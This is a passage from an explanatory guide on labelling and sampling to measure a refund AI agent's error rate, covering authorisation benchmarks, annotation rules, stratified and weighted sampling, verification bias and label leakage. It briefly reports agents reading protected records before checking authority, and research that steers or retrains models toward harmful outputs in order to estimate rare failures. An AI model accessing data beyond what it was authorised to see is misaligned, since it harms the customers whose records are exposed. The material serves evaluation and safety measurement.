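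Labellers who already know how a case ended may find it hard to judge the agent's conduct fairly. Labellers should therefore decide first whether the agent acted reasonably, using only records from before it acted, and then open the later evidence to answer the remaining questions.

### DeputyBench: scoring by what actually held

One benchmark takes a clear position on whether an agent should get credit for being lucky. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, test whether agents in simulated companies respect limits on what a requester may have done. They define authorisation as a function

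A(a, r, W, P) = 1 if the action is authorised, and 0 if not

where a is the action, r is the request and conversation, W is the complete state of the world and P is the organisation's rules. Reading a protected record counts as an action. The agent never sees all of W, only the evidence Eₜ that it has gathered by time t. A separate function, D(a, r, Eₜ), describes what this evidence warrants: allow, deny or unknown. For the son's refund, A is 0 but D is "allow".

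Zhao and Lin score every action by A, whether or not the agent checked. An agent that opens a confidential record without checking commits a violation only if the condition for opening it was false. To keep agents from passing by luck, the benchmark runs each task in two versions of a company whose records differ in the deciding fact. For example, an agent has to pay an invoice to a new recipient, who has passed verification in one version but failed it in the other, where the agent may not open the bank details. An agent that opens them before checking will do so in both versions, because it cannot yet tell which version it is in, and will commit a violation in the one where verification failed.

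This choice lets a program compute the label from logs and records, without a model judge or guesses about what the agent had in mind. The label also reflects what matters to the people concerned, because a confidential file has still been read even if the agent then refuses the payment. Of the 1,115 violations in unauthorised versions, 78.3% were premature reads of protected records, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the agent had gathered enough evidence.

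Counting such reads as violations can lower a model's score substantially. Google's Gemini 4 Neon handled both versions correctly in 59.3% of pairs, but would have reached 92.7% if Zhao and Lin had excused violations that consisted only of reading. OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra would have risen only from 59.8% to 64.8%. Zhao and Lin justify the strict count by arguing that access beyond need is itself a violation, and they publish both figures.

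A more serious objection is that each request in live traffic arrives only once. If 2% of requests are unauthorised, an agent that never checks authority will be right about it 98% of the time, and no second version of the request will reveal that it doesn't check. Zhao and Lin also treat company records as trustworthy, but the shop's account records were six hours out of date. In that situation, scoring by A penalises the agent for a mistake that none of its checks could have prevented.

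The shop should probably still base its main error rate on the actual facts, because an undeserved refund costs money whatever the agent knew. But it should also record whether each decision was reasonable given what the agent could see. It could use pairs too, by replaying some live requests in a test system with the deciding fact reversed. If the agent still pays the son when his account permission is visibly marked "withdrawn", it isn't checking the permission.

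### Separate axes and ordered rules in Im's guideline

The study by Im shows what a guideline with several questions looks like in use. Two annotators labelled 120 simulated airline and retail episodes on three yes-or-no axes:

- Task correctness: did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse an illegitimate one?
- Policy compliance: did it avoid violating the policy?
- Commitment correctness: did it change the data when it should have, and leave the data alone when it should not?

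An agent that confirms a request properly but applies it to the wrong item passes on policy and fails on task and commitment. In the final labels, 43% of episodes failed on task, 31% on policy, 44% on commitment and 54% on at least one axis. Im chose the episodes partly because automated evaluators disagreed about them, so these shares do not describe a typical agent, but they illustrate how much the failure rate depends on what counts as failure.

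The guideline requires annotators to rely only on the policy document and the observed evidence, not on how agents usually behave, and to judge each axis separately. They first establish what the policy permits, then whether its preconditions held, and only then compare the agent's actions with the facts. This order presumably makes a polite transcript less likely to influence how they read the policy. Five exception rules cover markers that end a conversation, customers who leave before the agent could act, failed attempts to change data, transfers to a human, and several changes in one episode.

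### Piloting the rule

Im's annotators practised on one episode before they froze the guideline, which was too little. In the first round, they agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of episodes. They then met, as planned for cases of low agreement, and decided to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, so an agent that corrected its own mistake would now pass.

When the two annotators relabelled the episodes independently, agreement rose to 74%, but Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, fell from 0.317 to 0.306. Both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the chance agreement in the kappa formula from about 49% to 63%. Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to such shifts, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. It is therefore unclear how much the new wording helped the annotators recognise violations and how much it only made them more lenient.

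The annotators found another gap when they met to settle their remaining disagreements. Some customers had confirmed a change and then left before the agent made it. The annotators added a rule that the agent must still make the change, and applied it to seven episodes. A pilot of 50 episodes drawn in the same way would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, obtained much closer agreement on authorisation alone. Their guideline gives one lawful and one forbidden example for each of 14 kinds of authorisation, and their three annotators were unanimous on 186 of 200 cases. In one lawful case, the agent refunds $75 under an employee's active delegation, which has a $100 limit. A refund becomes forbidden once somebody revokes the delegation behind it. These cases were easier than Im's, because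 each concerned a single action and the annotators saw contrasting versions together. Still, paired examples take little effort to write, and they show labellers exactly which fact matters.

In a sensible pilot, the refund shop would have two labellers independently label about 50 requests, including some known to be difficult. They would discuss every disagreement, rewrite the rule and try it on fresh requests. The shop would then freeze the rule and throw away the pilot labels.

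### When to allow "cannot tell"

Labellers need a "cannot tell" option for cases where the evidence packet lacks a necessary fact or the policy supports two readings. Jing and colleagues let annotators mark a case as unclear when the policy supported two readings. Experts called two of their cases lawful, but both remained open under a strict reading because the surviving approval did not restate who had the right to issue it. Labellers who choose "cannot tell" should have to name the missing fact or ambiguous clause, because otherwise they could use the option to avoid hard cases.

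When errors are rare, a few "cannot tell" labels can greatly widen the range of possible error rates. If a sample of 1,000 refund requests contains 2 errors and 10 requests marked "cannot tell", its error rate could be from 0.2% to 1.2%. The shop should publish this range instead of dropping the ten, because the agent may well err more often when records are incomplete.

US agencies classify a payment as "unknown" if they cannot determine whether it was proper or have not finished reviewing it when the report is due. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, put improper payments in fiscal year 2025 at $186 billion, including $153 billion of overpayments. GAO says this total counts payments with insufficient documentation as improper. CRFB's *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025* lists $14 billion of unknown payments, $8 billion of technically improper payments and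 $10 billion of underpayments. Excluding the unknown and technically improper payments would lower the total by about 12% without preventing any wrong payments.

### Changing the rule

When the rule changes, new error rates can't be compared directly with those from earlier months. Suppose the shop measures an error rate of 0.20% in May, adopts the goodwill exception for undeserved refunds below €10, and measures 0.15% in June. Relabelling May's decisions under the new rule gives 0.14%, so the agent did slightly worse in June, even though the measured rate fell by a quarter.

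To make this correction, the shop has to keep the old evidence packets. It should relabel the errors and some of the decisions it had marked correct, because a new rule can turn those into errors. Each label also needs version numbers for both the labelling rule and the returns policy, because a policy change alters what the agent should do from that day on, while a rule change alters only how the shop grades decisions.

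### A one-page rule for the refund agent

The amounts and time limits below are examples.

1. Unit. Give one label to each request, from the customer's first message to the agent's refund, refusal or handover to a person.
2. Evidence. Use the trace, the order and account records, the payment ledger and the returns policy in force when the agent acted. Ignore how the agent usually behaves and how pleased the customer seemed.
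3. Reasonableness. Look only at what the agent could have found before it acted. Could a careful employee have made the same decision? Write down the answer before opening later evidence.
4. Authority. Did this person have the right to make this request at that moment, whether or not the agent checked?
5. Policy. Work out whether the policy required a refund, a refusal or a handover, and compare this with what the agent did. Note separately whether it skipped a mandatory check of identity, delivery date or earlier refunds.
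6. Task. Did the right amount reach the right card, or did the customer receive the refusal or handover?
7. Main label. Write "error" if the agent acted for someone without authority, decided differently from what the policy required, or failed to complete the task. Otherwise write "correct". Report skipped checks and unreasonable decisions separately.
8. Exceptions. Apply the first that fits.
   - The customer left before confirming the request: "correct" if the agent changed nothing. If the customer had confirmed it, the agent still had to finish.
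   - The payment system failed: "correct" if the agent retried successfully or handed over.
   - The agent handed over because it could not open a necessary record: "correct".
   - The agent fully reversed its own mistake before the conversation ended: "correct", with a note, unless it had disclosed private data.
   - The agent made several payments: judge the total.
9. Cannot tell. Use this only if you can name a missing fact or an ambiguous clause. Ask the shop for the fact and wait up to 14 days.
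10. Examples. A €75 refund at the request of someone with the buyer's permission to claim up to €100 is correct if the policy allows it. The same refund an hour after the buyer withdrew that permission is an error.
11. Version. Record the versions of this rule and of the returns policy. Change this rule only between reporting periods, and relabel a sample of old decisions when you do.

Under this rule, the son's refund is an error and counts towards the error rate. It carries a note that the decision was reasonable and the agent skipped no mandatory check, so the shop knows to look at the employee's delay in updating the account instead of at the agent.

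## Choosing which decisions to label when errors are rare

The refund shop now has a rule for labelling a decision, but it can't afford to apply the rule to all 100,000 decisions each month. If an expert needs ten minutes to read the trace and check the records, 1,000 labels take about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. Suppose the shop pays for 1,000 labels a month and the experts never make a mistake. The agent makes 200 errors in 100,000 decisions, and what the shop learns about them depends on which 1,000 decisions it picks.

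### A simple random sample

The simplest method is to draw 1,000 of the month's decisions at random, with equal probability. Such a sample contains two errors on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%, so the agent would look perfect in roughly one month out of seven. In another 14% of months, the sample would contain four or more errors, and the shop would report at least double the true rate.

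The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lies from the truth. For a random sample, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true error rate and n is the number of labels. With p = 0.002 and n = 1,000, it comes to 0.141 percentage points, which is large next to a rate of 0.2%. Even if the sample happens to contain exactly 2 errors, Wilson's interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.73%. If the developer then halved the number of errors, the next sample would contain 1 on average instead of 2, and nobody could tell the improvement from luck. Bringing the standard error down to a tenth of the error rate would take about 33,000 labels, a third of all the decisions.

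The shop should spread its sample over the whole month, even though reviewing a single day would be more convenient. Suppose 60 of the 200 errors happen on one day because of a faulty price feed. If the shop labels all 3,300 or so decisions from one randomly chosen day, it will usually measure an error rate of about 0.14%, but 1.8% if it picks the bad day. The standard error of this method is 0.30 points, twice that of the random sample, even though it uses more than three times as many labels.

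A sample without errors still puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 labels without an error, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the agent errs in fewer than about 0.3% of decisions. That still allows nearly 300 errors a month. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 labels without an error, and even an agent with an error rate of 0.05% would have only a 22% chance of passing that test.

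*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation that recorded no failures in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's model o4-mini. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be just over 0.1%. The rule also assumes that somebody would have recognised any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harm from a drug. If the shop's experts recognised only 80% of errors, 1,000 clean labels would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.37%.

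### Sampling risky decisions more often

The shop usually has some idea which decisions are likely to be wrong before anyone labels them. Suppose its risk rules flag 5,000 decisions, such as expensive refunds and refunds to customers with several earlier claims. These high-risk decisions contain 150 of the 200 errors, a rate of 3%. The other 95,000 contain 50 errors, a rate of about 0.053%. Each group is a stratum, a subgroup that the shop can sample at a different rate from the other.

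To estimate the overall error rate, the shop multiplies the rate it finds in each stratum by that stratum's share of all decisions:

estimated rate = 0.05 × (e₁/n₁) + 0.95 × (e₂/n₂)

Here e₁ and n₁ are the numbers of errors and labels in the high-risk stratum, and e₂ and n₂ are the same counts for the other stratum. If the shop finds 15 errors in 500 high-risk labels and none in the other 500, the estimate is 0.15%. Dividing the 15 errors by all 1,000 labels would give 1.5%, more than seven times the true rate.

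The standard error of the weighted estimate is

√(0.05² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + 0.95² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two strata. The table compares several ways to spend the 1,000 labels.

| Design | High-risk labels | Other labels | Errors found on average | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 50 | about 950 | 2.0 | 0.141 |
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 15.3 | 0.105 |
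| Neyman allocation | 281 | 719 | 8.8 | 0.096 |
| Mostly high-risk | 900 | 100 | 27.1 | 0.220 |

Neyman allocation is the split with the smallest standard error. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces it to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. Each stratum's share of the labels is proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no label. This product is 5,000 × 0.171, or about 853, for the high-risk stratum and 95,000 × 0.0229, or about 2,179, for the other. The high-risk stratum therefore gets 853 / (853 + 2,179), or 28%, of the labels.

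The low-risk stratum gets 719 labels, even though errors are scarce there, because each error found there has a large effect on the estimate. One error among those 719 labels raises the estimate by 0.13 points, while one among the 281 high-risk labels raises it by only 0.02. If the shop put 900 labels in the high-risk stratum, it would find plenty of errors, but its estimate would be worse than one from a simple random sample.

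The gain from Neyman allocation is useful but modest. A simple random sample would need about 2,170 labels to match its precision. The standard error also makes the estimate look slightly more precise than it is, because 719 low-risk labels contain no errors about 68% of the time. In those months the estimate is usually near 0.15%. If the shop calculates the standard error from the sample alone, it gets about 0.05 points, half the true standard error, because the low-risk stratum contributes nothing. The rule of three gives a more realistic limit, because 719 labels without errors are still consistent with an error rate of up to 0.42% in that stratum.

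### When nobody knows the error rates in advance

Neyman's rule requires knowing the error rate in each stratum, which is what the shop wants to find out. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), Marsigli and Lopez de Haro of Amazon consider the rule generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models for this reason. They instead give each stratum labels in proportion to its size. The refund shop would then label 50 high-risk decisions and 950 others, with a standard error of 0.140 points, hardly better than without stratifying.

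Their objection is fair, but the shop doesn't need very accurate guesses. Suppose it believes the low-risk error rate is 0.005%, less than a tenth of the true rate. Neyman's rule would then assign 559 labels to the high-risk stratum and 441 to the low-risk one. The standard error would be 0.110 points instead of 0.096, still well below that of a random sample. Labels from earlier months would probably give a good enough guess, as long as the shop never treats a stratum as error-free because its labels showed no errors.

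A firm could also adjust how it splits labels among strata as results come in. *TS-Neyman* proposes doing this with a version of Thompson sampling, a technique that repeatedly draws plausible values for unknown quantities and acts on them. A stratum with few labels so far has a wide range of plausible values, so it still receives some labels. This approach requires labels to come back quickly, but Marsigli and Lopez de Haro point out that firms often order theirs in a single batch.

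Using a model's scores as guesses is riskier. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tests a rule that estimates an item's uncertainty from its automatic score s as s(1 − s), which is close to zero when the score is close to 1. For one of the systems tested, the rule assigned too few labels to the group with the highest scores. Humans labeled only 77% of those items positive, so the group was much more uncertain than its scores implied. In the refund shop, if a risk model were confidently wrong about some kind of refund, too few of those refunds would likewise be labeled.

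### Finding errors and measuring how common they are

The equal split finds about 15 errors and Neyman allocation finds about 9, but Neyman allocation gives a better estimate of the error rate. A developer who wants examples of errors to fix would therefore choose the equal split, while a manager who wants to know the error rate would choose Neyman allocation.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) shows that a sample large enough to estimate the failure rate can miss many of the prompts that produce failures. In its experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, responded to 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with five responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554.

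They also trained a classifier on the first five responses to rank the prompts that had not failed yet. Of the tenth ranked riskiest, 40.8% failed in the longer run, compared with 16.0% of all the ranked prompts. This is a good way to find failures, but the 40.8% isn't the model's failure rate. Some of the 1,554 prompts may also be false alarms. An automatic judge labelled the responses, and when one of the researchers labelled 200 of them without seeing its verdicts, 19% of those it had labelled failures were acceptable. Each additional response labelled for a prompt is another chance for such a mistake.

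The refund shop can partly reconcile the two aims by treating its most suspicious decisions as a third stratum and labelling all of them. Suppose its risk model picks out 200 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. Because all 200 are labelled, they add no sampling error, and the estimate weights them by their share of all decisions, 0.2%. The shop can divide the remaining 800 labels between the other two strata by Neyman's rule. It would then find about 26 errors on average, with a standard error of 0.105 percentage points. This is as precise as the equal split and finds many more errors, but it requires a risk model that can produce such a list.

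This works only if the shop finalizes the list before anyone starts labelling. Errors that an expert finds by following up a lead, such as a strange refund, stay out of the estimate because nobody knows how likely those decisions were to be selected.

### Checking only the flagged decisions

Many firms label only the decisions that a detector has flagged. Suppose the shop uses its high-risk rule as the detector and can afford to label all 5,000 flagged decisions. It finds 150 errors, and because these are the only errors it knows about, the rule appears to have a sensitivity of 100%. The actual sensitivity is 75% (150 of 200 errors), because the unlabeled decisions contain another 50.

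This verification bias makes an agent look better when the shop checks fewer decisions. If the shop narrows its rule so that it flags only 2,000 decisions, 100 of them errors, the rule still appears to catch every error, and the measured error rate falls from 0.15% to 0.10% even though the agent hasn't changed.

Some questions can be answered by labeling only flagged cases. For its precision metric, Meta samples Facebook or Instagram posts that it has already acted against and labels whether each one broke the rules. This is a reasonable way to estimate how often its actions against posts are wrong, but the sample excludes any violations that Meta overlooked.

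A single accuracy figure can hide such omissions. In the refund shop, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) argues that platforms should report precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) instead. It recommends estimating recall with a stratified sample that includes unflagged posts, using a classifier to form the strata.

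Medical researchers have the same problem when patients with an abnormal scan are more likely to have a biopsy. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

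The standard correction applies the cancer rate among each group's biopsied patients to the whole group. This gives about 67 expected cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans (100 × 50/75) and 50 among the 400 with normal scans (400 × 5/40). The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%. The correction assumes that, within each group, the patients who had a biopsy resemble those who did not.

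The correction becomes unstable when there are few known misses. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if 2 of the 40 patients with normal scans had cancer, 87% if 1 did, and 100% if none did. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

The refund shop would have an even harder time. With the equal split, it would typically find 15 errors among 500 flagged decisions, which represent 150 errors among all 5,000 flagged decisions. If it found no errors among 500 unflagged decisions, it would estimate the sensitivity at 100%. If it found one, that error would represent 190 among all 95,000 unflagged decisions, and the estimate would drop to 150/340, or 44%. The true value is 75%, but the shop can't get close to it with samples this small. It would need to label about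 19,000 unflagged decisions to find even ten of the missed errors. A shop with 1,000 labels should probably estimate its error rate and admit that it doesn't know the detector's sensitivity.

Unflagged decisions also need the same quality of review as flagged ones. Suppose an expert with full records checks the flagged decisions, and someone else only skims the transcripts of the rest. The second reviewer would miss most undeserved refunds, so the detector would seem to miss very few. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

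### Pinterest's daily sample

Two strata make only crude use of a risk score, because a decision just above the threshold has the same chance of selection as the most suspicious one. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, instead gives each item its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year and estimates what share of users' views went to content that broke a given policy.

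1. The system lists every item that anyone saw that day, with its number of views C and a risk score s from Pinterest's existing safety models. If an item has no score, the system fills in a substitute such as the day's median.
2. It calculates a weight for each item, w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε). The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and both are 1 in production. The small constant ε is a floor that keeps every item's chance above zero.
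3. It divides each weight by the sum of all weights to get the item's selection probability p, and draws a sample of, for example, 10,000 to 100,000 items, depending on the policy.
4. A language model labels each sampled item against the written policy. The risk score has no influence on the label. People check a random subset of the items.
5. The system gives each label a weight proportional to 1/p, which undoes the oversampling of risky items, and calculates the estimate with a confidence interval.

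The last step uses an estimator that Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz introduced in 1943:

estimated share = Σ(CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/pᵢ)

Both sums run over the sampled items, and Yᵢ is 1 if item i breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. In the refund shop each decision would count once, so C would be 1 throughout. (If the shop set C to the amount each customer requested, it would get the share of money wrongly decided instead.)

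Suppose the shop makes each high-risk decision 19 times as likely to be sampled as each low-risk one. Since there are 19 times as many low-risk decisions, about half of the labels go to each group. In a sample of 4,000, the shop might find 60 errors among 2,000 high-risk decisions and 1 among 2,000 low-risk ones. The unweighted error rate is 61/4,000, or 1.5%. After weighting, each high-risk decision counts as 1/19 of a low-risk one, so the estimated error rate for all decisions is (60/19 + 1)/(2,000/19 + 2,000), or 0.20%.

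The risk model can be quite poor without biasing this estimate. Dobi and colleagues simulated a score that had become much worse at separating violations from harmless content. On average, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value in relative terms, but the confidence interval became 63% wider because the sample contained fewer violations. Labeling only flagged decisions does bias the estimate when the detector gets worse, because it finds fewer errors and the agent appears to improve.

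This protection depends on the floor. Without it, if the risk model gave refunds below €10 a score of zero, they could never enter the sample, and no weighting could recover the 60 errors they contain. But a tiny floor isn't enough to measure them well. If an item has one millionth of the usual chance of selection, the system will almost never draw it, and when it does, that one label will dominate the estimate.

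### How much the weighting gains, and when it fails

In production, weighting by risk raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples 6- to 11-fold, depending on the policy, compared with weighting by views alone. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check them, but Dobi and colleagues published a simulation that anyone can repeat, using 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% break the policy.

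With 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, about 20% of the sampled items were violations, far more than before, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1.

If two items have the same number of views, one with a score of 0.9 is nine times as likely to be sampled as one with a score of 0.1 when γ is 1, and about 6,500 times as likely when γ is 4. The few low-score items that the system draws at the higher setting then get very large weights, so the estimate depends mostly on whether any of them is a violation.

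Dobi and colleagues watch for this with the effective sample size, a measure from the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ²

where aᵢ is the weight of label i, here Cᵢ/pᵢ. If all 1,000 labels have the same weight, the result is 1,000. If 999 have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 1,000, it is about 4. In the simulation with γ = 4, it was only about 1% of the number of labels.

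A low effective sample size is a useful warning, but it isn't a direct measure of precision. In the refund example with 4,000 labels, it would be about 2,200, even though the estimate is as precise as one from a random sample of over 7,000. It depends only on how uneven the weights are, not on where the errors lie. In the simulation with the degraded risk score, the interval widened while the effective sample size hardly changed, so Dobi and colleagues also monitor the number of violations in the sample. They advise using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

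Other data suggest the gains vary a lot. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro compared sampling methods on 342,035 cases from a deployed classifier with an error rate of 0.44%. With 500 labels, stratified sampling was as precise as a random sample 2.6 times as large. The multiple was 4.2 for weighting by the model's scores and 6.3 for the two methods combined. With 2,500 labels, the combination had no clear advantage over weighting alone. On a small breast cancer dataset, weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling.

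The refund shop could start with γ = 1 and a floor that gives every decision at least, say, a fifth of the average chance of selection. Then no label could have more than five times the weight it would have in a simple random sample. Whoever draws the sample needs to save each decision's selection probability at the time, because the risk model may change, making it impossible to reconstruct the weights later.

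### Rerunning a model to estimate rare failures

Several methods published in 2026 estimate far rarer failures by generating new outputs instead of sampling past ones. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may handle a request well many times and still fail on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it chose at random in the usual way, 74.0% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

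To avoid so many attempts, Angell and colleagues modify the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become more common. They sample answers from this unsafe version and then correct for the change:

estimated failure probability = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if an automatic judge labels answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(x) is the unsafe version's probability of giving it. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, uses the same idea as Pinterest's weights. With 500 samples, it could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

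Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further by retraining the model to produce the rare event, and estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in one group of tests, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as repetition, even with training included. However, in tests of events rarer than one in ten million on a very small model, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to compare two similar agents.

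Extreme weights are a problem here too. If the modified model seldom produces one kind of failure that the original model favours, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high. Reichherzer and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring failures where they are common and extrapolating back. They push a model further in the opposite direction from its safety training until it fails often, then use the probabilities of the failed outputs to estimate how quickly the failure rate is changing. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement.

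Another approach is to search for difficult inputs instead of modifying the model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated many versions of simple mathematics problems and found that failures clustered in a few versions. In one problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction was 2/7. By sampling such inputs more often and correcting for the oversampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling.

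The refund shop wants to know how many of last month's 100,000 decisions were wrong, which is a different question from the one these methods answer. Its log contains only one attempt at each decision. Rerunning a request would require the same version of the model, the order records as they were at the time, and a simulated customer who responds to whatever the agent writes. The first three methods also need access to the model's internals or its word probabilities, which an outside labeller, or a shop that rents the model from a supplier, may not have.

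They also need an automatic way to recognise a failure. Kim and colleagues knew the correct answer to every problem they generated, and Reichherzer and colleagues used fixed tests, such as a program that looks for one unsafe way of comparing passwords. A fixed test could have judged the €80 headphone refund correctly only if its writer knew about the holiday extension.

A program can easily detect when the agent refunds more than the order's price, but such overpayments may be too rare to show up in 1,000 labels. The supplier could rerun a set of typical requests in a test system and estimate the probability of an overpayment for each. But Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. To estimate how often overpayments are likely to happen in practice, the supplier would therefore have to draw its test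 requests at random from the shop's real inbox, with a known probability of selecting each one.

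## Keeping the agent's own answer out of the label

Once the refund shop has drawn its sample, an expert has to judge each decision. The quickest way is to show the expert the trace, point to the refund and ask whether the agent was right. But an expert who sees the agent's answer first may accept refunds they would have refused if they had started from the order record. This is an example of label leakage, which happens when the agent's answer shapes the label or the label reaches the agent. The first usually hides some of the agent's errors, and the second lets the agent pass tests without doing the work.

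### How the agent's answer gets into the label

Suppose the agent writes "faulty item, within return window" on a ticket and closes it. A month later, an expert reads the ticket, sees a valid return on record and approves the refund. The only evidence that the return was valid is the agent's own note, so the expert's label repeats the agent's answer even though nobody showed the expert a verdict. The shop could also create this problem by asking the agent to draft labels for experts to approve, or by having the model that runs the agent grade the agent's work.

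Medical researchers call the extreme form incorporation bias, in which the result of the test under study becomes part of the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates it with a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. Surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so it helps determine the outcome it is supposed to predict. The article finds the same fault in three studies of how well police officers recognise drug impairment, which used sobriety tests as both the test and the reference.

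A milder form of this problem occurs when the person applying the reference standard merely knows the test result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this diagnostic review bias and warns that a positive result may make readers search the reference scan more carefully. The refund shop's experts might spend longer on a refund if they know a checker flagged it, which would make the checker look better than it is.

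Medicine has no standard correction that the shop could use. Catalog of Bias, a reference work on research errors, notes that incorporation can falsely raise or lower a test's measured accuracy. In *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) conclude that the effect of design flaws may vary between situations.

### What copying does to the error rate

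Suppose labellers copy the agent's verdict in a share c of cases and label the rest correctly. If the agent's true error rate is e, a labeller records an error only when the agent was wrong and the labeller did not copy it:

measured error rate = (1 − c) × e

With c = 0.4, an agent that gets 10% of its decisions wrong appears to get 6% wrong. In the refund shop, labels for all 100,000 decisions would show 120 errors instead of 200.

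Copying the agent's verdict does harm only when the verdict is wrong, so the relevant c is the rate at which labellers copy wrong verdicts. That rate could be higher or lower than the overall rate of copying. Labellers probably notice a refund of €8,000 for an €80 item whatever the agent concluded, and are more likely to accept a plausible mistake.

If c stays constant, halving the agent's errors also halves the measured rate, so the shop can still follow the trend. But labellers may copy more as they get used to an agent that is usually right. The testers in Anthropic's permission study, for example, refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. If c rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the measured rate would fall from 6% to 4% even if the agent had not changed.

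Copying does more damage when the shop uses the same labels to test a replacement. Suppose every case requires either a refund or a refusal, and the current agent is wrong in 10% of cases and the candidate in a different 5%. With c = 0.4, the labels repeat the current agent's mistake in 4% of cases. The candidate answers those cases correctly but is marked wrong. Its measured error rate is therefore 9%, compared with 6% for the current agent, so the shop would keep the current agent even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

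### How much people copy

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers that measured how a model's suggestions affect human labels. In the main part, the workers marked which themes appeared in 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4.

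Of the themes GPT-4 suggested, 40% won a majority among workers who had not seen the suggestions, and 81 to 87% did among workers who had, depending on how the screen presented them. The share without a majority fell from 60% to 13–19%, so seeing the suggestions reversed the majority's decision on roughly 70 to 80% of the themes it would otherwise have left out.

GPT-4's measured performance improved accordingly, though its answers had not changed. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had read its suggestions.

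Several signs a manager might use to detect copying would have been misleading. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's suggestions in advance, the share of suggestions that all five workers accepted rose from 8% to 38%, which a manager could easily mistake for the result of better training. Workers with suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers, and they failed simple comprehension questions about as often as the others. They took longer too, averaging at least 66 seconds per quotation compared with 54 for the unaided group, though they also had to rate the suggestions. Telling them that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect.

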